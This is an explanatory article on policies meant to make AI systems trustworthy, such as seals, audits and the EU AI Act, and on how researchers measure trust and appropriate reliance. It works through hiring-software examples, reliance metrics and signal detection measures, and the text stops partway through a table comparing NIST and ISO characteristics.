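# Policies to make AI systems more trustworthy, and how to tell whether they work

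## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Through policies for trustworthy AI, governments, companies and standards bodies try to make AI systems deserve people's trust and to help people recognise the systems that do. One such policy is disclosure, in which a developer publishes or shares information about a system's quality, limits or use. A certification label shows that a third party has found that a system meets set criteria. In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system examines the system or its developer against stated criteria. Lawmakers also set penalties, and some measures are aimed at users, through training or what appears on their screens. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, found that the United States, China and the European Union were all basing legislation on the concept of trustworthy AI.

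Suppose that a firm of 200 people buys software that ranks job applicants. The vendor's website shows a seal from an outside body that certifies trustworthy AI. The firm's personnel manager cannot test the software, but feels better about using it because of the seal. The seal is good news only if three conditions hold. First, the software must rank applicants well for this firm's jobs, without treating some groups unfairly. Second, the certifier must have granted the seal because of that quality, and would have refused it to a worse product. Third, someone must act differently because of the seal, since reassuring the manager does not by itself help applicants. For example, the vendor might fix a fault in order to qualify, or the manager might choose this product over a worse one.

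### What the words mean

Trust here means a person's attitude of accepting vulnerability to a system or institution because they expect it to do what matters to them. This definition draws on the two that dominate the research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extends the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both definitions require the person to have something to lose, so a manager who has already picked a candidate and glances at a system's ranking out of curiosity is not trusting it.

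Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that justify trusting it for a given task. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy a person judges the system to be, which may be quite different from how trustworthy it is. Reliance is observable behaviour, such as following a system's ranking or letting it draw up a shortlist alone. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

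Trustworthiness, trust and reliance influence one another only loosely. In the usual psychological model, which Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a system's actual trustworthiness affects how trustworthy people think it is, which affects how much they trust it and, in turn, how they behave. People form their impression quickly and from limited cues. They may say they trust a system but not use it, because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Lee and See add practical obstacles, such as having no time to switch the automation on. Conversely, participants in a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet advice from either source shifted their judgements by similar amounts. Time pressure can also increase reliance. A manager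 with 900 applications and one afternoon may well follow the system's ranking whatever she thinks of it. Surveys of attitudes are therefore a poor substitute for records of what people do, and measuring reliance requires its own methods.

### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

A person can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. The four combinations of trust and trustworthiness for the hiring software are as follows.

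| | The software deserves trust for this job | The software does not deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager trusts it** | Able candidates reach the interview and the manager saves time | Misuse: bad rankings go through unchecked and able applicants lose out |
| **The manager does not trust it** | Disuse: the firm falls back on a worse method, and able applicants lose out to that | The firm avoids the harm and keeps looking |

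The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from research on automation, and Lee and See give examples of both. In one case of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, but the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Disuse seldom causes an accident, and nobody investigates losses such as a good job candidate whom a firm never noticed.

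Credentials can cause misuse as well as prevent it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, recall the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her false degree hid this from her patients, who were not especially gullible.

A policy that only raises trust moves people from the bottom row of the table to the top row in both columns, so it reduces disuse but increases misuse. In the 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to the project of rebuilding trust: "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." In O'Neill's view, the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. The aim should be for people to place and refuse trust intelligently, so the first question is who is trustworthy.

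Both trust and trustworthiness come in degrees, so a table with four cells is a simplification. Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis against a system's capability on the horizontal axis, with a diagonal where the two match. They call this match calibration. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability.

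A hypothetical example shows why a policymaker should care about resolution. Half the ranking tools on a market are right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half are right 60 per cent of the time. A manager who expects any such tool to be right 75 per cent of the time is correct on average, but her expectation doesn't help her choose between two products. A seal that only the better tools could get would let her tell them from the worse ones, whereas a seal that raised her confidence in every tool would make her average expectation too high without helping her choose.

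People can also trust a system too uniformly when its reliability varies by task and over time. Software that ranks clerical applicants well may rank engineers badly, and an update may change how well it ranks either group. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how closely trust follows such differences. A single seal for a whole product does little to help people make these distinctions.

The evidence that Lee and See collected suggests that people who are inclined to trust may be better than others at judging when to rely on a system. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. This is only one experiment, and Lee and See offer only a possible explanation, that trusting people may adjust better to what a system can do.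 Still, the result is a reason to doubt that teaching general suspicion of AI would make people more discerning.

### What makes trust warranted

Mayer and colleagues found three characteristics recurring in earlier research on why one person trusts another. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important client. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Lee and See matched these with properties of automation: performance (what it does), purpose (why its designers made it) and process (how it does it).

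Performance is the easiest of these to measure in a hiring tool, but it is not enough to make the tool trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with 95 per cent accuracy. Even if that figure is right, a judge who sentenced people by the curve of their mouths would violate due process, however accurate the method. Much the same objection would apply to an employer who sorted applicants by their faces. Predictability is not enough either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Because employees can predict this, nobody risks reporting a problem. Hiring software that marks down every applicant with a career gap is just as predictable.

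Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from cooperation. A person may work with someone they distrust if a third party will punish any betrayal, because they are then hardly vulnerable. Heavy legal penalties on vendors could have the same effect, since employers might buy hiring software from a vendor they don't trust if they have confidence in the courts. Such a policy would be working even if surveys never showed more trust in AI.

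The most exact account of warranted trust comes from computer science. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use the word "contract" for what a system is trusted to do, and argue that the contract must be explicit. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI include requirements that could serve as contracts, such as accuracy, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can fulfil it, so it may be trustworthy to one contract but not to another.

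Jacovi and colleagues conclude that even trust in a model's correctness depends less on its overall score than on whether users can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, software that is right about half of all job applicants is no better overall than a coin toss. But if it is right in 90 per cent of applications for one kind of post and 10 per cent for another, equally common kind, a manager who knows this can follow it for the first and ignore it for the second.

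On one definition, trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people trust a system, changing how well it works (damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of the original trust was warranted.

Their example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a buyer who goes by the interface will often be right. But if someone quietly made the model worse and left the interface unchanged, the buyer would trust it as much as before. That trust was unwarranted even while the model was good and nobody was harmed. A certification seal can work the same way. If the seal is expensive to apply for and the certifier checks little, sealed products may still be better than average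 only because prosperous vendors make them, and buyers who trust the seal will do well until one of those vendors ships a bad product.

People who rely on a seal trust a system without looking inside it. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust, because it comes from the system's behaviour under evaluation or from an expert's opinion, not from the system's reasoning. It requires both a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation, one that a system can pass only if it can keep the contract. Such an evaluation is hard to arrange for fairness, for example, because there are several formal measures, each captures a different aspect, and no system can satisfy them all. Testing for one measure therefore doesn't show whether a system meets the others.

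The causal test is hard to apply in practice to trust that rests on reputation, because such trust changes slowly. If a certifier built its reputation over ten years, trust may not drop during an experiment that degrades a certified product for a week, even though it would follow quality quite closely over several years. A null result in a short trial therefore does not prove that the trust was unwarranted.

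### Can people trust a machine at all?

Many philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is based on a mistake. Freiman explains that the objection grew out of work on trust between people, which distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Someone whose friend gives away a secret has been betrayed and is owed an apology, while someone whose car won't start is only disappointed.

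Mark Ryan developed the argument that AI can be relied on but not trusted most fully in 2020. Freiman also sets it out, as do Durán and Pozzi. On an affective account, trusting means expecting the other party to act out of goodwill, which software doesn't have. On a normative account, it means believing that the other party ought to do something and would be to blame for failing, but software cannot bear blame. On a rational account, it means calculating that the other party will probably do what is expected. AI can meet that standard, as can a lamp, but Ryan replies that this is only reliance. Ryan would have people say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

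Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and the story built around it a marketing narrative. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, warned that malicious developers would try to escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their software. Freiman also worries that calling machines trustworthy assigns responsibility to things that cannot bear it and so weakens accountability, but expects the phrase to remain in use despite the criticism.

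Defenders of trust in AI have several replies, and Durán and Pozzi find a problem with each. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a limited kind of agency to AI. They compare it to that of a Berlin door key, which helps impose a rule on tenants because they cannot remove it from the lock without locking the door. It is hard to see how something with so little agency could be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues proposed that a person trusts a system when they rely on it and have stopped checking it. Durán and Pozzi ask why this counts as trust rather than just reliance without checking.

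Philip Nickel argues that a doctor who lets software settle certain questions gives it discretionary authority, and that the software's makers have an obligation to deserve that authority. Margit Sutrop holds that trust in present-day AI is trust in the people and institutions behind it. Durán and Pozzi reply to both that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do.

Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, has since reversed the order, treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property of it. When relying on a system is appropriate, trust is how little a person monitors it, or how strongly they believe it is reliable. One advantage of this view is that researchers can measure most of what it involves. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks betrayal is central to trust, and Ferrario does not expect it to.

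Everett and colleagues report a psychology study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say "I trust the moon". This does not refute Ryan, since people may be making exactly the mistake Ryan describes. But policies still have to account for users who expect of a product what they would expect of a person they trust.

Whether "trust" is the right word for AI matters little for policy. Those who defend the word accept that a system must at least be reliable, and Ryan asks for the same thing without calling it trust. The sceptics are right that software cannot pay damages or feel ashamed. That is a good reason to count the conduct of the people who run a system as part of its trustworthiness, and to be wary of any label that mentions only the software.

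### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, partly to promote "trustworthy" AI. The Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some uses outright and classes others, such as recruitment software, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks to an acceptable level. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) criticised the draft Act for equating a system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, they concluded that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust and was overselling what its regulation could achieve. In their view, citizens might not respond with trust, and any trust they did give might not match what the systems deserved.

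In the hiring case, an official may find a certain rate of wrong rejections acceptable because the software saves employers time. But the applicants it wrongly rejects bear that risk, and they had no say in accepting it. Acceptability is also a threshold, so it doesn't distinguish software that barely meets it from software that is far better. It therefore doesn't help the manager choose between two lawful products.

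The drafters' focus on risk is defensible because regulators can inspect a risk file but not goodwill, and a legal minimum may keep the worst products off the market. The criticism therefore applies less to the Act's risk rules than to the promise that trust will follow from them.

### The system, its developer and its regulator

The question "Do you trust AI?" can be about a product, the company that sells it or the authority that oversees both, and a person may trust one but not another. Research that Lee and See summarise found no reliable relationship between people's trust in general and their trust in a particular party. Trust in a supervisor came from the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation came from perceived support and justice. A campaign that improves a regulator's reputation may therefore not increase trust in a hiring tool.

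However, trust in an institution can replace trust in a person or product. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, an applicant who believes that the regulator catches bad hiring software does not need an opinion of the vendor. This saves everyone effort, but whether the trust is justified depends on how well the regulator does its work.

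An organization can also misuse a good AI system, and a seal that covers only the software would not reveal this. For example, a vendor might sell an accurate tool for ranking applicants and pass their data to a broker. Freiman quotes Metzinger's observation that robust AI makes an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically. Freiman also describes a stronger view from Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, who doubt that trustworthiness can come as a ready-made label at all and would trust only the democratic and political culture around a product.

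### How a policy can work

There are two routes by which a policy of this kind can do good. It can change the systems, or it can change which systems people rely on. A little arithmetic shows why there is no other. Let *q* stand for the quality of the decisions that each option yields, where the options include every tool on the market, with and without human checking, and also human judgement unaided. Let *s* stand for the share of decisions that people give to each option. The average quality of all decisions is then

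*Q* = *s*₁*q*₁ + *s*₂*q*₂ + *s*₃*q*₃ + …

and nothing can move *Q* except a change in some *q* or some *s*.

The two kinds of tool described earlier are right in 90 and 60 per cent of cases. If each has half the market and nobody checks their output, *Q* is 75 per cent. If a certification rule pushes the worse vendors to improve their tools to 80 per cent, *Q* rises to 85 per cent, even if no employer switches tools or has heard of the rule. If the tools stay the same but an accurate seal leads employers to move three in ten of all decisions from the worse tools to the better ones, *Q* rises to 84 per cent. A single measure, such as publishing error rates, may do both by guiding buyers and embarrassing vendors into fixing their products. Penalties mainly affect the systems, and user training affects reliance.

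In a third outcome, only belief changes. Managers report more trust after the seal appears, but every *q* and *s* stays the same, so *Q* remains at 75. Apart from the cost of the scheme, this does no harm as long as nothing else changes, but people who trust more may check less. Suppose managers had been reviewing the rankings and catching a fifth of the mistakes, so that 20 of every 100 decisions went wrong. If they stop reviewing because of the seal, 25 go wrong, with the same software and the same market. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture by O'Neill, applies the same standard to audit. Trust is valuable to those who place it only if it is well placed, though misplaced trust can be worth a good deal to people who make a living by duping others. A survey of the managers before and after the seal would show trust going up, even though five more applicants in every hundred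 got the wrong decision.

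## How to measure whether reliance is warranted

Most research on trust in AI depends on surveys, which can miss what people do with a system. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on the subject use questionnaires. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to record what people do with a system's advice and know which advice was right.

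### What a trust questionnaire measures

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, for example that the respondent is confident in the system, and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between the two kinds of rating and concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve into one trust score.

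Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The failing chatbot gave false answers, for example that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video.

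The researchers then used factor analysis to check how many underlying attitudes were needed to explain the pattern of answers. A model with a single attitude fitted poorly, scoring 0.887 on an index where 0.95 or more counts as good. A model with two attitudes, trust and distrust, scored 0.952, but missed the usual standard on another common index. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of the −1 that would make them exact opposites. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report two scores and never merge them.

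A score that merges trust and distrust can hide a policy's effect. Suppose a vendor publishes its software's error rates, and a manager learns that the software ranks clerks well and engineers badly. Her trust and distrust may both rise while her merged score stays the same. That score may also match the score of a colleague who has never used the software and has no opinion of it.

The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes isn't conclusive. Spain and colleagues found the same split for automation in 2008, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field. But they used the same scale, and people sometimes misread or skim negative statements, which can produce a second factor without a second attitude. Scharowski and colleagues concede this, but point to theory and to how people felt while watching. Positive feelings correlated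 at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If trust and distrust were opposites, the two correlations would be equal in size. However, a habit of agreeing with favourable wording might also produce that difference. Reporting two scores is safer either way, because anyone can merge them later.

### Why trust scores say little about appropriate reliance

The questionnaire does detect large differences between systems. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it gave absurd answers, such as that the sky is brown. However, the participants only watched and had no decision to make, and few products on the market fail that plainly.

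Some studies of "trust" measure reliance rather than an attitude. Scharowski's doctoral dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the example of a 2019 paper by Lai and Tan that defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction. A policymaker who reads that an intervention "increased trust" has to check whether the researchers recorded an attitude or reliance.

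Where researchers have recorded both, self-reported reliance on an AI system correlates moderately with how often people follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425, which means self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The behaviour measured was following advice in general, whether good or bad.

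Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured how often people switched to correct advice separately from how often they resisted wrong advice. In their experiment, people with higher trust scores switched to correct advice more often but resisted wrong advice less often. Both effects were small and nearly equal in size. Because they ran in opposite directions, nobody could tell from the trust score alone whether the gain or the loss was larger.

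Most trust questionnaires ask about a system as a whole, which is part of the problem. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the United Kingdom assess 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. The researchers prepared five sets of cases that differed in how well the AI performed, and showed each participant one set. The choice of set explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in participants' case-by-case ratings. It explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in their answers to a 30-item trust questionnaire afterwards, so the general questionnaire hardly reflected how good the predictions had been.

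Case-by-case ratings may also fail to separate trust from related judgments. Ventura and colleagues asked separately about trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and the three answers correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93. Most participants seem to have given the same overall judgment three times. Their trust also didn't move closer to the system's actual performance over the 15 cases, though about half an hour is a short time to learn how a system behaves.

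Questionnaires are still worth using to find out why people behave as they do. If managers ignore a good product, their answers may show whether they distrust the vendor or are just confident in their own judgement.

### Deciding twice

The simplest behavioural measure of reliance is how often people's final decisions agree with the AI's advice. But this also counts cases where the advice had no influence, such as a manager who would have picked the same candidate anyway. To find out what people would have done alone, researchers ask each participant to decide, show them the AI's advice, and then let them decide again. Psychologists have long used this design to study advice between people.

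Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on it, both of which use only the cases where the person and the AI at first disagree. Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong:

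relative self-reliance = cases in which the person holds firm ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose a personnel manager sorts 100 applications into "interview" and "reject", and then sees the software's verdicts. They disagree on 30 applications. The software is right on 20 of these and the manager on 10. She switches to the software's verdict in 8 of the 20, so her relative AI reliance is 40 per cent. She keeps her own decision in 7 of the 10, so her relative self-reliance is 70 per cent. Switching corrected 8 of her decisions and spoiled 3, a net gain of 5. Accepting every verdict would have produced a net gain of 10.

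Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The manager does not meet this standard because the software does better alone than the two do together. Sometimes nobody could meet it. If a system's errors are random, and nothing about a case indicates that the advice is wrong, the best policy is to follow the system whenever it is better than you on average and otherwise to ignore it. Low scores may then reflect the advice rather than the person's judgement.

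The researchers recruited 200 people online and asked them to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, twice each, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a fixed payment. The AI generally classified 86 per cent of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it classified exactly half correctly, because otherwise each participant would have seen only two or three pieces of wrong advice.

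Participants who saw the advice without any explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.59 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 71.87 per cent. They switched in about 30 per cent of cases when the AI was right and about 28 per cent when it was wrong, so the quality of the advice seems to have made almost no difference to them. Someone who switched at random at a similar rate would have scored much the same. This is not very surprising, as people are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews. Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a high figure means little by itself, because a person who never changes their mind scores 100 per cent.

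Larger collections of data show people doing somewhat better. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they took its advice in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong. Mostly, though, people were reluctant to change their answers.

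### Three ways to classify a response

When a question has two possible answers, there are eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision. Researchers do not agree on what to call them. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found three views. The traditional view leaves out the first decision and covers only whether the person ended up right, given the advice. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, concerns whether the technology's influence on people did good or harm.

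| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
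| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

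These definitions classify the same case differently. Suppose a manager and her software both wrongly reject the same applicant. On the traditional view this is over-reliance, although the software did not change her decision. On the appropriateness view it is not, which avoids attributing her mistake to the software but leaves out a real harm, since she might have looked again if the software had not agreed with her. The dominance view names every combination, but its names can mislead. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" describes a person replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one, which is exactly what the designers hoped for.

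To find out which measures researchers use, Raees and Papangelis searched Scopus and the ACM Digital Library for work published since 2018. Of the 729 results, they kept the 22 full, peer-reviewed papers that reported experiments with people and measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance from behaviour. Ten papers took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. In twenty of the 22, participants made a decision before they saw the advice.

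Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, which leaves less evidence on how often people reject good advice. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Many also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether they were right to do so. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not settled on common measures. The studies' results also conflict on which interventions help.

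Studies can use the same name for different measures. The manager with 30 disagreements gave in to wrong advice three times. Her over-reliance is 30 per cent if it is measured as a share of the 10 cases in which she was right and the software wrong. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as a share of all initial disagreements, which makes it 10 per cent. Anyone who compares two policies across two studies has to check what each study divided by.

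### Telling good advice from bad

The two relative measures often move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw explanations without them, but rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. It is hard to tell from two such changes whether people's judgement improved or they just became more willing to follow advice.

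The overall share of appropriate responses is not enough to show whether reliance is warranted. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise that share, even if they understand it no better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the researchers found no sign that the explanations' effect on following advice depended on whether the advice was right.

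Signal detection theory separates the two. Researchers first used it to describe how well an observer picks out a faint signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. Here the signal is correct advice. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve: a share of 50 per cent becomes 0, a share of 84 per cent becomes about 1, and a share of 16 per cent becomes about −1. Then

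*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) ÷ 2

The first quantity, *d*′ ("d prime"), measures discrimination, or how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is zero when they accept both equally often. The second, *c*, measures their general willingness to accept advice. It is negative when they lean towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

In an invented example, a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Users can accept or reject each piece, and rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision. Policy A might put a reassuring seal on every product, and policy B might show a warning when a case is unlike those the system has handled well.

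| | Before any policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| *H* | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *F* | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.81 |
| Willingness, *c* | 0 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| Cases handled correctly, out of 100 | 70 | 80 | 86 |
| Total cost, if accepting wrong advice costs 5 and missing correct advice costs 1 | 54 | 68 | 38 |

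Policy A has made users readier to accept all advice, but it has not improved *d*′, their ability to tell good advice from bad. The usual measures have still improved, with users accepting 84 pieces of advice, up from 62, and handling 80 cases correctly, up from 70. Accuracy has risen only because most of the advice happens to be good.

A policy can raise both reliance and accuracy and still be harmful overall if the errors it adds do more harm than the ones it prevents. Suppose accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as failing to follow correct advice. Before either policy, users failed to follow 24 pieces of correct advice and accepted 6 pieces of wrong advice, so the total harm was 24 + (5 × 6) = 54. Under policy A, they fail to follow only 8 pieces of correct advice but accept 12 pieces of wrong advice, and the total rises to 8 + (5 × 12) = 68. Under policy B, they also fail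 to follow only 8 but still accept 6, and the total falls to 8 + (5 × 6) = 38.

The five-to-one ratio is an assumption, and the verdict on policy A depends on it. The policy prevents 16 missed opportunities and causes 6 extra acceptances of wrong advice, so it does net harm if accepting wrong advice is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as missing an opportunity. Policy A would be fine for software that recommends films, but probably not for software that tells a doctor which patients can safely go home. Policy B does better at any ratio. An evaluator who doesn't know how harmful each error is can still report *H* and *F* separately and let others apply their own weights.

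The same arithmetic helps to explain a result from Berger and colleagues. They compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without having seen any AI advice. This procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disputes where it was right and 53 per cent of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a *d*′ of about 0.48, close to the 0.43 for people who received the advice directly. The main difference was in *c*, which was about −0.31 for the second person and 0.63 for people who received the advice directly. Most of the gain thus seems to have come from siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. As with policy A, this also led to more wrong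 answers when the AI erred, and a hospital would want to know how serious those errors are.

Signal-detection measures need a fair number of AI errors to be reliable. If users' true rate of accepting wrong advice is 30 per cent, the rate observed in a sample of 20 wrong pieces of advice could easily be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent by chance. The problem gets worse as systems improve and errors become rarer. Researchers can choose cases where the AI errs more often, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but people who keep meeting errors may grow warier than they would be at work. A smaller problem is that *z* is infinite when someone accepts all or none of the advice of one kind (right or wrong). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, used a standard correction,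 adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, a user who accepted none of 20 wrong pieces of advice would get an *F* of 0.5 ÷ 21, or about 2.4 per cent.

### From the laboratory to the office

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants had no special knowledge of the task, and most were paid online workers. They identified birds, found their way through mazes or judged film reviews. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Someone who earns a few cents for each right answer has less reason to think hard than a manager who will have to work with the person she hires. But the manager also has more reason to defer to the AI, because her employer has paid for it.

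Even experts seem reluctant to adopt correct advice. This reluctance appeared in all ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, which include dermatologists examining skin lesions and experienced doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopies. The laboratory figures cannot establish the size of the effect in a particular workplace.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice also changes their behaviour, since they may cling to an answer they have already given. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why their participants so seldom switched, and earlier research suggests that deciding alone first reduces over-reliance. At work, a manager usually sees the software's ranking before reading any applications. Experiments that make people decide first may therefore exaggerate under-reliance and understate over-reliance. One alternative is to show the advice at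 once and estimate what people would have decided alone from a separate group who never saw it. This keeps the task realistic, but researchers then have only a prediction of each person's first decision.

Most of the experiments also last only one session. A manager who uses the same software for a year will see some of its mistakes, and may learn from them or stop looking for them.

All of these measures need a known right answer, which is their most basic limit. Researchers can know whether a hotel review is fake, but they can't find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. If they treat the firm's past hiring decisions as the right answers, they will count a manager as under-relying on the software when she overrules it to correct an old prejudice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that there may be no single right answer for personal and moral advice.

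Reliance is harder to measure for chatbots and other systems that write text, because users do not simply accept or reject the output. A manager who asks for a summary of an application may keep two sentences, rewrite a third and miss an invented qualification in the fourth. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how to measure appropriate reliance in such work. A researcher can plant a known error in a summary and record who catches it, which gives a fair measure of over-reliance for that one error. But competent readers may disagree about whether the manager was right to keep the other sentences.

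## How to measure whether an AI system deserves trust

A manager who follows her software's rankings nine times in ten may be sensible or careless, depending on how good the rankings are. To find out which, an evaluator needs an estimate of the software's quality that does not depend on users' opinions. The evaluator lists the properties that matter for the task, chooses an indicator for each, tests the software, and keeps checking after people start to use it. Most problems arise from the indicators, because a score can improve while the property it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

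### Properties and indicators

Evaluators often start from an official list. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers technology in general. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and gives a longer list of characteristics as examples. The table shows the two lists side by side and adds an invented indicator for hiring software.

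| NIST characteristic | Nearest ISO terms | A possible indicator for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
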